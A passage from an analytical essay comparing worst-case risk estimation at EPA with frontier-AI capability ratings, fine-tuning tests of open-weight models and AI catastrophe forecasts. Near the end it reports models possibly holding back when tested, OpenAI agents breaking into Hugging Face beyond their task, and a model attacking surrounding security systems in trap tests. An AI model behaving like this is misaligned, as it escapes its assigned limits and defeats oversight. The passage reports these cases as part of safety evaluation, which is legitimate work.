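Finkel also accepted part of the case against upper bounds. He suggested that EPA produce central estimates for ranking hazards, perhaps by having scientists assign subjective weights to different theories. But he wanted to keep high estimates for screening and for setting standards, where he thought the public clearly preferred unnecessary expense to unnecessary illness.

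An industry group compared EPA's risk estimates to an inflated guess of how long a taxi would take to reach Dulles Airport, outside Washington. Finkel replied that a sensible traveller wants an inflated guess and allows for a possible 20-minute queue at the ticket desk, because missing the plane is much worse than arriving early.

McClellan and North answered that she would rather know the possibilities and how likely they are. In their example, the drive normally takes 30 minutes, but there is a 20 percent chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes and a less than 5 percent chance that the trip will take more than an hour. She can then decide how early to leave.

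Their version is better for travellers, because taxi drivers have made the trip many times. Nobody has a similar record of which theories of cancer turn out to be right at low doses, so the probabilities would have to come from expert opinion. McClellan and North supported asking experts but thought elaborate methods were worth the trouble only for the most important decisions. EPA had at least 189 hazardous air pollutants to assess. McClellan and North knew of no major regulatory decision that had used a full distribution based on the most extensive data for both potency and exposure.

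Both appendices rejected using an expected value alone when one theory gives a high risk and another gives none. McClellan and North agreed that, in theory, the expected value is the best single number for making a decision. But they thought officials should also be shown that the risk is probably either high or close to zero, and expected them to have little trouble understanding this.

Finkel thought central estimates were less scientific than they appeared. Critics wanted EPA to pool the results from all four groups of rats and mice instead of using only the most sensitive group, but he pointed out that if people resemble the most sensitive group, adding the other three makes the estimate worse. Critics also wanted EPA to assume that people live near a factory for about seven years (the average stay in one home) instead of 70. But someone who leaves may move near another factory that emits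 the same carcinogen.

He was less convincing on compounding. He argued that multiplying several 95th percentiles can make an estimate less conservative relative to the mean, which is true only if the mean of each factor is above its 95th percentile. By his own figures, a factor's mean and 95th percentile are about equal when one standard error is a factor of 25 in either direction. Quantities such as how much water people drink are known much more precisely than that.

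McClellan and North objected to the fourth step, though not to conservative defaults. They thought this step would discourage research and keep estimates high, because new research could lower an estimate only if scientists agreed that the old default was no longer plausible.

In one example, the standard method gave an upper-bound risk of 1.6 in 100 for people breathing formaldehyde at 1 part per million. Researchers then measured how much formaldehyde reached the tissue by counting the links it formed between DNA and proteins. Measurements in rats cut the upper bound to 2.8 in 1,000, and measurements in monkeys cut it to 3.3 in 10,000, about a fiftieth of the original figure.

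Suppose scientists considered both the first and last of these figures plausible. Finkel would have EPA keep the first, while McClellan and North would have it report both. If officials gave the two figures equal weight, the expected risk would be about 0.8 in 100, half the first figure and 25 times the last. So the first figure would still strongly affect the decision until scientists had nearly ruled it out.

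McClellan and North wrote that Finkel seemed to want a single number. This was largely unfair, since his second step gave officials a distribution, though only within the model EPA had already chosen. McClellan and North also wanted officials to make the value judgments. Finkel replied that they hadn't explained how this would work, since assessors can't show officials every possible interpretation of every study. He also didn't think officials could simply add a standard safety margin to a central estimate, because a margin that was ample for one chemical could be far too small for another.

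In its 2005 guidelines, EPA moved towards McClellan and North's position. It told assessors to begin with all the available evidence and use a default only where that evidence was insufficient. In 2009 another National Research Council committee suggested a different compromise, in which EPA would abandon a default if the evidence for an alternative was clearly superior.

### Congress requires a central estimate for drinking water

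In 1995 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have set rules for risk assessment across the government, but the Senate did not pass its own version. Congress adopted a narrower requirement in the Safe Drinking Water Act amendments of 1996. When EPA issues a drinking-water rule under the act's section on contaminant standards, it must publish the expected or central estimate of risk for each population, along with appropriate upper and lower bounds, as far as practicable. It must also identify the main uncertainties and the studies that could help resolve them.

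The law requires EPA to disclose these estimates but doesn't specify which one to use. In the same month, Congress required more caution in a law on pesticides in food, which required EPA to apply an extra tenfold margin of safety for infants and children unless reliable data supported a different one.

The water law also tells EPA to use the best available science, which has limited how cautious it can be. EPA had concluded that chloroform, a by-product of chlorination, probably caused cancer only above a threshold dose, but it still set its health goal for drinking water at zero. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down the goal because EPA had not followed its own view of the evidence. EPA could still make conservative assumptions when it lacked evidence, but not ones that contradicted evidence it had accepted.

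### The budget office tries again

In 2002 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to adopt or adapt the drinking-water standard when they published information about risks to health, safety and the environment. The following year, it asked the public how precaution affected federal risk assessments. EPA staff responded to the comments in a 2004 paper. They wrote that EPA tried to make sure it was unlikely to underestimate a risk, and that people who disagreed about how much protection was adequate would naturally disagree about whether an estimate was too conservative.

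In January 2006 the budget office proposed a bulletin that would have set technical standards for risk assessments across the government. It would have required agencies to give a range of plausible estimates when they quantified a risk and, in influential assessments, to highlight a central estimate where one was available. Supporters saw this as a way to make all agencies give officials the kind of information that the drinking-water law required from EPA.

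The National Research Council reviewed the draft bulletin at the budget office's request and in 2007 called it "fundamentally flawed". The reviewers supported better descriptions of uncertainty, but they thought the bulletin's definitions and standards were unclear and unsuited to the many kinds of risk that agencies assess. They also thought the budget office had not established what the bulletin would cost or whether agencies could carry it out. The budget office withdrew the bulletin, as the reviewers recommended, and later that year issued a memorandum of general principles with the White House science office instead.

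The rejection didn't show that central estimates were a bad idea, but a central estimate means little unless assessors say which kind it is. In the town example, the median is 0 cancers and the expected value is 3, and either could reasonably be called central.

### The whale decision of 2023

The D.C. Circuit ruled directly on worst-case assumptions in June 2023, in a case about the North Atlantic right whale. The whale's population had fallen from almost 500 in 2011 to about 368. The National Marine Fisheries Service, which licenses fishing in federal waters, must judge whether a fishery is likely to jeopardise an endangered species.

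Fishing ropes entangle and kill whales, but searchers find fewer than half of the whales that die. From 2010 to 2018, investigators traced only two deaths or serious injuries from entanglement to the United States and could not trace most of the others to any country. The Service assigned half of the untraced and unseen deaths to US fisheries, and estimated that the federal lobster and Jonah crab fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade. It said it was giving the whales "the benefit of the doubt", and admitted that its model very likely overestimated the chance that the population would decline.

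In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, Judge Ginsburg (2023) held for the court that the Endangered Species Act did not allow the Service's presumption. The Act's test is whether a fishery is "likely" to jeopardise a species, which he took to mean more likely than not. The Service had based its presumption on half a sentence in a congressional report from 1979. He contrasted the Act with the Clean Air Act, in which Congress explicitly told EPA to set air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety".

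Ginsburg also argued that every side of a decision can have a worst case. Fishery closures could destroy thousands of jobs, and a presumption in favour of one protected species could harm another. Nichols and Zeckhauser had made a similar point about substitute chemicals.

Ginsburg's comparison of 46 deaths with two is less persuasive. Two counts only the deaths that investigators found and traced, so it isn't a best estimate of the true number. The Service assigned half of the unknown deaths to the United States. That share could be too high, since most of the traced deaths were in Canada, or too low. Ginsburg acknowledged this and accepted that the choice might have been reasonable, but he objected that nobody could tell what the Service would have chosen without its presumption.

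He went further for cases in which experts can't assign even rough probabilities. If they can't make a reasoned prediction, he wrote, the Service's own rules require it to disregard the effect. This is also a presumption, but it favours the fishery. For the town's water supply, it would mean ignoring the possibility of 10 cancers because nobody could say how likely it was.

The D.C. Circuit (2023) cancelled the Service's opinion for the two fisheries and told it to reconsider the resulting limits on fishing gear. The Service had estimated that those limits would cost lobstermen $50 million to $90 million over six years. The State of Maine's *Court Decision a Major Win for Maine's Lobster Industry* welcomed the ruling and accused the Service of distorting the science. *Turning Tides*, an article in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, objected that the ruling weakened protection for endangered species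 and would stop the Service from using predictive models to judge whether a species was in jeopardy. The second objection overstates the ruling, because Ginsburg expected the Service to make predictions and said courts would defer to those made without favouring either side.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *The Endangered Species Act and the Precautionary Principle* argued that the decision could affect other cases. For carcinogens, its reach probably depends on the wording of each law. EPA can still err on the side of caution where Congress has asked for a margin of safety, but it has less room to do so where a law calls for a judgment of what is likely. In 2024 the Supreme Court also ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so judges now have more say over how much caution a law permits.

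### "Gold standard science" and EPA's changes

President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, cites the whale case as an example of the misuse of science. The order says agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions and scenarios only where a law requires it or they are otherwise pertinent to the decision.

It is unclear how much this restricts upper bounds. EPA defines a plausible upper bound as one that the true risk is unlikely to exceed, but the assumptions behind the bound need not be highly unlikely. Scientists might think a linear model has a 50 percent chance of being right and still use it to calculate an upper bound. An official could also argue that a high estimate is pertinent to any decision about safety.

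The order also requires agencies to be open about their data, models and uncertainties. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended it as a way to restore public trust in science. Thousands of researchers signed an open letter objecting that it would let political appointees decide which scientific work met the standard. Nichols and Zeckhauser had wanted accountable officials to decide how cautious to be, but scientists to estimate the risks.

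EPA's decision in April 2026 to move away from IRIS values raises the same question. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade group, had urged EPA in 2025 to stop using them in its rules. But the decision gives the offices that write regulations a larger role in estimating toxicity, which brings risk assessment closer to risk management. Critics of upper bounds had asked for decades for the two to be more clearly separated.

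Formaldehyde also became a test of how EPA handles uncertainty about models. McClellan and North used it in 1994 to show how new science lowers estimates. But in 2024, IRIS published a new assessment based on cancers in exposed workers. Its upper-bound estimate of the lifetime risk from breathing 1 part per million was a little over 1 in 100. That is close to the original estimate of 1.6 in 100 and about 40 times the estimate from the monkey data.

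In December 2025, EPA proposed to drop this cancer estimate from its evaluation of formaldehyde. It also proposed to replace a model in which every exposure carries some risk with a threshold approach, in which low exposures carry none. EPA would base its limit on the level that irritates the eyes and airways, reasoning that people protected from irritation would also be protected from cancer.

Finkel and George Gray, who once led EPA's research office, had argued in 2021 that it isn't enough to show that a chemical has a threshold somewhere. Reducing exposure still prevents harm if it stays above the threshold, but prevents none if it was already below. They therefore wanted scientists to estimate where the threshold lies and calculate a lower statistical bound on it, so that officials could see whether a lower threshold would change their decision. Such a bound is itself a conservative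 estimate. They reasoned that it would also encourage companies to pay for larger studies, since more data could narrow the uncertainty and raise the bound.

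## Where worst-case estimates enter decisions about AI models

AI developers also have to decide what to do about harms that nobody can count. They are mostly concerned about large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, as "agents", carry out tasks on a computer. Developers worry that a model will help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems. They can't observe attacks that haven't happened, so they judge the danger by testing what the model can do.

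OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, have published rules for these judgments. OpenAI calls its rules the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. The details differ, but a cautious estimate usually takes shape like this:

1. The company defines a threshold, a level of capability that calls for stronger protections. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for example, is meaningful help that enables novices to create known biological threats.
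2. Testers measure the model with its safeguards removed or discounted. Sometimes they also train it to be more harmful, as an attacker might.
3. They compare the results with pass marks, with the scores of human experts or with earlier models.
4. If the company can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold, it applies the stricter protections.

Unlike EPA's procedure for carcinogens, which produced a numerical upper limit on potency, this one assigns the model to a category, with no stated probability that the model belongs in it.

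### Ratings for capabilities that companies could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. The company's policy required the stricter standard for any model that had reached a threshold or that Anthropic had not yet found to be far enough below one. The policy also let the company apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed.

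Anthropic's protections for Opus 4 included filters that checked conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic expected the filters to block some harmless questions, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also wanted practice with the protections before they became necessary, a reason for caution that doesn't depend on any estimate of risk. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its previous model had not needed them but that models in the near future were increasingly likely to. The company has since rewritten its policy, and version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside review.

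In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the rating a precaution. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5 the next month.

OpenAI first applied this reasoning to cyberattacks in February 2026 and explained it in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the tests and safeguards for a model that writes software. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of serious software flaws. OpenAI studied past incidents that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced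 flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It tested flaw-finding with competition puzzles, complete attacks with a simulated network, and consistency with CVE-Bench, a collection of real flaws in web applications.

All three tests are easier than a real attack. The simulated network, for instance, has no defenders who might notice an intruder. OpenAI therefore considered success on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. If a model failed one, OpenAI could rule out the rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could not rule out the rating this way and treated the model as High.

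This is like using an upper bound to screen chemicals, and a model that passes may still be unlikely to be High. Suppose experts give a new model a 10 percent chance of being High, and suppose the tests are passed by every High model and 30 percent of the others. If the new model passes, its chance of being High is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30), or about 27 percent. Under OpenAI's rule, it would get the same rating at 27 percent as at 90 percent.

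The scoring rules also raise the results. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in biology, it counts refusals to answer as successes. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately safe answer on 8.3 percent of the questions in one test, so the rule could raise its score by up to about 8 percentage points. On the competition puzzles, the model gets credit if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the model has a 72 percent chance of getting credit for the puzzle (1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>).

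Small differences can decide a rating. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough to be rated High. That model scored 87 percent on CVE-Bench, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent, and the two did equally well on the puzzles.

Others who report these ratings often leave out the doubt behind them. Fortune (2025) wrote that the High rating for ChatGPT agent meant the model could give novices meaningful help. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's caveat about GPT-5.3-Codex, but also a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called it the first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity. Nichols and Zeckhauser had complained that EPA's warnings about its upper bounds were lost in the same way.

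### When the evidence caught up

OpenAI's own assessment soon justified the precaution for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

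On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a well-defended operating system starting from an ordinary account.

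These are much stronger grounds for a rating than a failure to rule something out. They still require some inference, because the definition refers to "many" systems and OpenAI described complete attacks on only a few. The rating changed the conditions of Astra's release but didn't prevent it. Two days later OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards, described in its *Safety overview* (2026), and limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

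OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion, while scientists may need decades to learn whether a chemical causes cancer in people. The speed depends on the kind of harm, because testers can watch a model break into a browser on their own computer but can't safely find out whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

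OpenAI can add filters to a model that runs on its own computers. It loses that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone can download and change them. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

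They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and computing power worth at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its trainers want. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version to answer biology questions and search the web, and another to solve 264 cybersecurity puzzles.

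The main comparison was with o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated below High.

| Area | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better than o3 on one test, worse on the others |
| Biology, tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About the same as o3 on average |
| Cybersecurity puzzles | Below o3 |
| Simulated networks | No successes without hints, and none for o3 either |

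Other ways of improving the cyber results added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. They thought a well-funded attacker might make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

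According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety committee concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High, and OpenAI released the model. OpenAI used its estimate for screening, as the FDA did with lead acetate in hair dye. Screening works only if the estimate is close to the worst case.

Wallace and colleagues gave several reasons why their worst-case estimate might be too low. They had fairly little training data, and none of it included previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple. An attacker might also train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

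Other assumptions probably made the estimate too high. The High threshold in biology concerns novices, but Wallace and colleagues noted that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of their training data. The worst case therefore seems to combine a person who knows little biology with a team that has expert knowledge and a large budget, which is like multiplying several high estimates together. This combination could still arise if one expert team altered the model and published the result for everyone. People have already published versions of other open-weight models with their refusals removed.

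The comparison with rival open-weight models was also cautious. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rivals the same harmful training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the danger. But they warned that developers shouldn't look only at what each release adds, because a series of models could reach High through steps that each seem unimportant.

### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and harm

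A capability rating covers only part of a risk. It is closest to the step in the National Research Council's 1983 scheme used to determine whether a substance can cause cancer. The rating leaves out the equivalent of exposure, such as how many people would use a model to attack others and how often they would try.

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, have tried to estimate the missing parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They calculated

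annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × loss per successful attack.

Suppose 200 groups each make 5 attempts a year, 10 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The annual loss is $100 million. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 50 percent, the loss rises by a factor of 1.5<sup>4</sup>, to about $506 million.

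To estimate how much AI changes each factor, the SaferAI team asked experts what would follow if a model could solve test problems of a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the answers. Each run used one expert's estimates for every factor, so the total reflected any tendency of that expert to give high or low figures.

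The published results are mean losses, relative to a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, and the range that covers the middle half of the simulated outcomes. The means are expected values, as Nichols and Zeckhauser had wanted for chemicals. A quarter of the outcomes lie above the range. In the one scenario that human experts assessed, a ransomware attack on a smaller business, even the mean was above it. The mean of a lognormal quantity lies above this range when the quantity is uncertain by a factor of about 15 or more.

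Such a mean depends heavily on the highest values that the experts consider plausible. For factors such as the number of attackers, the SaferAI team used a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the values are 1, 2 and 30, the mean is 6.5, more than three times the most likely value of 2. If an estimator who considers the effect of AI gives 1, 3 and 5 instead, the most likely value rises to 3 but the mean falls to 3. In two of the nine scenarios in the published results, current AI appeared to reduce the total risk, partly because the estimators thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and partly because, as in this example, their ranges were narrower than the original ones.

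Those estimators were five invented experts played by a language model, which assessed the full set of scenarios with one human checking its answers. Nine human experts also assessed one of the scenarios, and their estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the model's. The 95th percentile of a lognormal quantity can never be ten times its mean, so the choice of who makes the estimates can matter more than the choice between a mean and an upper bound.

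The SaferAI models also make one clearly conservative assumption, that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities. In the invented case, if safeguards kept AI out of three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise occur, the annual loss would be about $200 million instead of $506 million. A mean based on such an assumption can still be too high. The SaferAI team advised against basing decisions on its exact numbers yet.

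Other quantitative work also reports figures that are not upper bounds. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) proposes a score for biological weapons meant to resemble expected casualties per incident. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues suggested that a developer might one day be able to say it was 90 percent confident that a model's expected annual damage would exceed $1 billion, which would be a lower bound on expected damage.

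### A laboratory trial with novices

Most tests of AI and biology use written questions or tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of 57 novices, is an example. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would also need practical skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI helps people acquire those skills.

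In a trial from June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The assessors did not know who was in which group. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests, and they included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had put under ASL-3 protections a month before the trial began.

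The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so, as did five without it.

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% | 2.1 |
| Forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

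The trial had too few successes to measure the ratio precisely. The ratio's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the forecasters may have been right about the ratio, although they greatly overestimated how many people with AI would succeed. The trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner.

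The 1.4 is an expected value and the 2.62 is an upper limit, which an assessor could easily misuse. Multiplying the limit across the three core tasks would suggest that AI might make success on all of them 18 times as likely. But the same statistical model gave an upper limit of only 2.35 for completing the whole core sequence, and part of the difference comes from compounding.

The trial suggests that written tests overstated how much the models of mid-2025 could help a typical novice. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Although the trial covers only one kind of task, it also gives a reason to distrust expert forecasts of AI's effects, which the SaferAI models rely on.

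The trial is weaker evidence that Anthropic was wrong to protect Opus 4. It takes only one unusually able or persistent person to build a weapon, so the average result can understate the risk. Some participants barely used the models, and 40 percent of those given AI never uploaded an image to a model. There is also no agreement on how much extra success counts as "meaningful" help. Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, particularly as models and their users improve. As of early October 2026, no comparable trial with that year's models seems to have appeared.

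### What tests can miss

Worst-case testing can also make a model look safer than it is. If testers give poor instructions or inadequate tools, the model may fail at something it can do. In the earlier example, every High model passed the test, so failing proved that a model was not High. If weak testing made half of High models fail, a model that failed would still have about a 7 percent chance of being High, not much less than the 10 percent experts estimated beforehand.

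A model might also recognise that it is being tested and hold back, or behave better than it otherwise would. Switching off its refusals doesn't necessarily solve this. A test can also lack questions hard enough to find a model's limit. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, so its score is only a lower bound on its capability.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tests for misuse measure how much a model would help a human attacker, so they leave out harm from agents that go beyond their assigned task, as these did.

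OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Removing safeguards makes an estimate of capability more cautious, but it can make the test more dangerous. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the incident and the early evidence on Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards throughout training.

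It also built a new test with traps, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original conditions. Astra never attempted one, which is encouraging if it took the situation to be real, but less so if it recognised the traps.

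## Whether worst-case estimates would misdirect AI safety effort

Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument holds only if assessors exaggerate some hazards more than others, the hazards compete for the same resources, and decisions follow the estimates.

Much more is known about some AI hazards than others. Banks can count the customers who lose money to faked voices, but no AI model has yet helped to start an epidemic, so there are no victims to count. Developers test whether models would help with biological weapons and cyberattacks on the assumption that safeguards have failed, but they learn about harms such as false legal advice from products in ordinary use. Anyone comparing these two kinds of assessment would have the problem that EPA had with benzene and lead.

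Decisions also follow the ratings fairly closely. Once OpenAI treats a model as High in biology or cybersecurity, it applies stronger safeguards. But a rating doesn't specify how much a company should spend on one hazard compared with another.

The condition about shared resources is the most doubtful. A specialist in viruses can't easily switch to studying biased hiring software, and a company can pay for more safety work by delaying a product. Safety projects are more likely to compete for computing power, senior staff's time and lawmakers' attention.

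### A hypothetical example with three hazards

Suppose that three AI hazards cost the same to remove and that the harm from each is lognormally distributed. Hazard A resembles a harm already on record, and hazard C resembles an unprecedented catastrophe. The figures are invented and could be in deaths or dollars.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B | Hazard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median harm | 100 | 10 | 1 |
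| Standard deviation of the logarithm (σ) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Uncertain by a factor of about | 1.8 | 37 | 1,100 |
| Expected harm | 105 | 51 | 457 |
| 95th percentile | 164 | 193 | 317 |
| 95th percentile divided by expected harm | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.7 |

A planner who can remove only two hazards and ranks them by the 95th percentile will remove C and B. Removing C and A instead would prevent 54 more units of expected harm. The planner chooses B over A because the bound exaggerates B's harm much more than A's, which is the mistake Nichols and Zeckhauser described.

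The bound also understates C's expected harm, since the mean of a lognormal quantity exceeds its 95th percentile when σ is above about 3.3. C still ranks first, but a planner who used the bound to decide how much to pay to remove it would pay too little. Ranking by medians would be far worse, because the planner would remove A and B, which prevents 155 units of expected harm, and leave C's 457 in place.

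These results assume C's distribution, which nobody could check. The worst 5 percent of outcomes account for 97 percent of C's expected harm. The worst 1 in 1,000, in which the harm exceeds about 50,000, account for two-thirds of it. The next table shows what happens if σ is slightly different, or if C's harm has an upper limit.

| Assumption about hazard C | Expected harm | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
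| σ = 3.0 | 90 | 139 |
| σ = 3.5 | 457 | 317 |
| σ = 4.0 | 3,000 | 720 |
| σ = 3.5, harm cannot exceed 10,000 | 130 | 317 |
| σ = 3.5, harm cannot exceed 1,000 | 53 | 317 |

C causes less expected harm than A if σ is 3.0, but nearly 30 times as much as A if σ is 4.0. These values correspond to uncertainty by a factor of 400 and by a factor of 3,000, which no expert could reliably tell apart.

A limit on harm matters just as much, but it doesn't change the 95th percentile. With a limit of 1,000, the 95th-percentile bound is six times C's expected harm, and A should come first. C should come ahead of A only if the limit is above about 5,000.

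That limit depends partly on the size of the unit. If one unit is 1,000 deaths, the world's population of about 8 billion is 8 million units, and the limit lowers C's expected harm only to about 410. If one unit is a million deaths, the limit is 8,000 units and the expected harm falls to about 120. Some people would reject either limit because they consider human extinction much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, since it would also prevent all future lives. The ranking then depends on a moral view as well as the evidence.

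### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of catastrophe

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of this kind are useless for public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use past accidents. An astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining the frequency of small impacts with physics. For human extinction caused by AI, there are no similar past events and no reliable theory, so forecasters have only their own judgment.

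Those judgments vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less. The median among the skilled forecasters was 0.38 percent.

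The upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates is 48 times the lower quartile. A lognormal distribution with that spread would have a σ of about 2.9, so hazard C's σ of 3.5 is not absurd. The comparison is loose because the spread measures disagreement among experts rather than each expert's own uncertainty.

If officials accepted even the lower median, the expected number of deaths would be 0.38 percent of 8 billion, or about 30 million, and AI would outrank almost every other hazard. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor worry about expected values. They wrote that a 1 percent risk of a catastrophe on this scale would seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. They compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any other consideration.

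They also argued that judges can't detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks from a forecaster's record. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it, while another knows the same probabilities but never reports less than 1 percent. Judges would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be confident that the first forecaster was better. Underestimates are easier to catch, since a forecaster who calls an event impossible gets an infinitely bad score under the first scoring rule if it happens.

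Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of the plausible range, which would effectively make the forecasts upper bounds. But they conceded in a footnote that the scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their range. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.01 percent and 1 percent should report about 0.5 percent, which is the expected value that Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted from assessors. That figure isn't a distortion, even though it looks high beside a middle value such as 0.1 percent.

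Their concern about who makes the forecasts is more convincing. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. If this raises the estimates, averaging more of them won't correct the bias.

In his contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates objected to averages for another reason. He put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent and argued that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to report the whole distribution, but a weaker reason to ignore the mean when deciding, because the mean is still the overall chance of catastrophe.

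### Treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and they opposed restrictions on AI development. They have since developed this position into a broader view, "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI with earlier inventions that had many uses and brought new risks.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) applies the charge of misdirected effort to AI misuse. It argues that limits on who can use advanced models would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most, because openly available models follow closely behind the best closed ones. To keep such capabilities scarce for longer, a government would have to license models and restrict the publication of weights. These rules would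 burden companies and ordinary users, and criminals would try to evade them.

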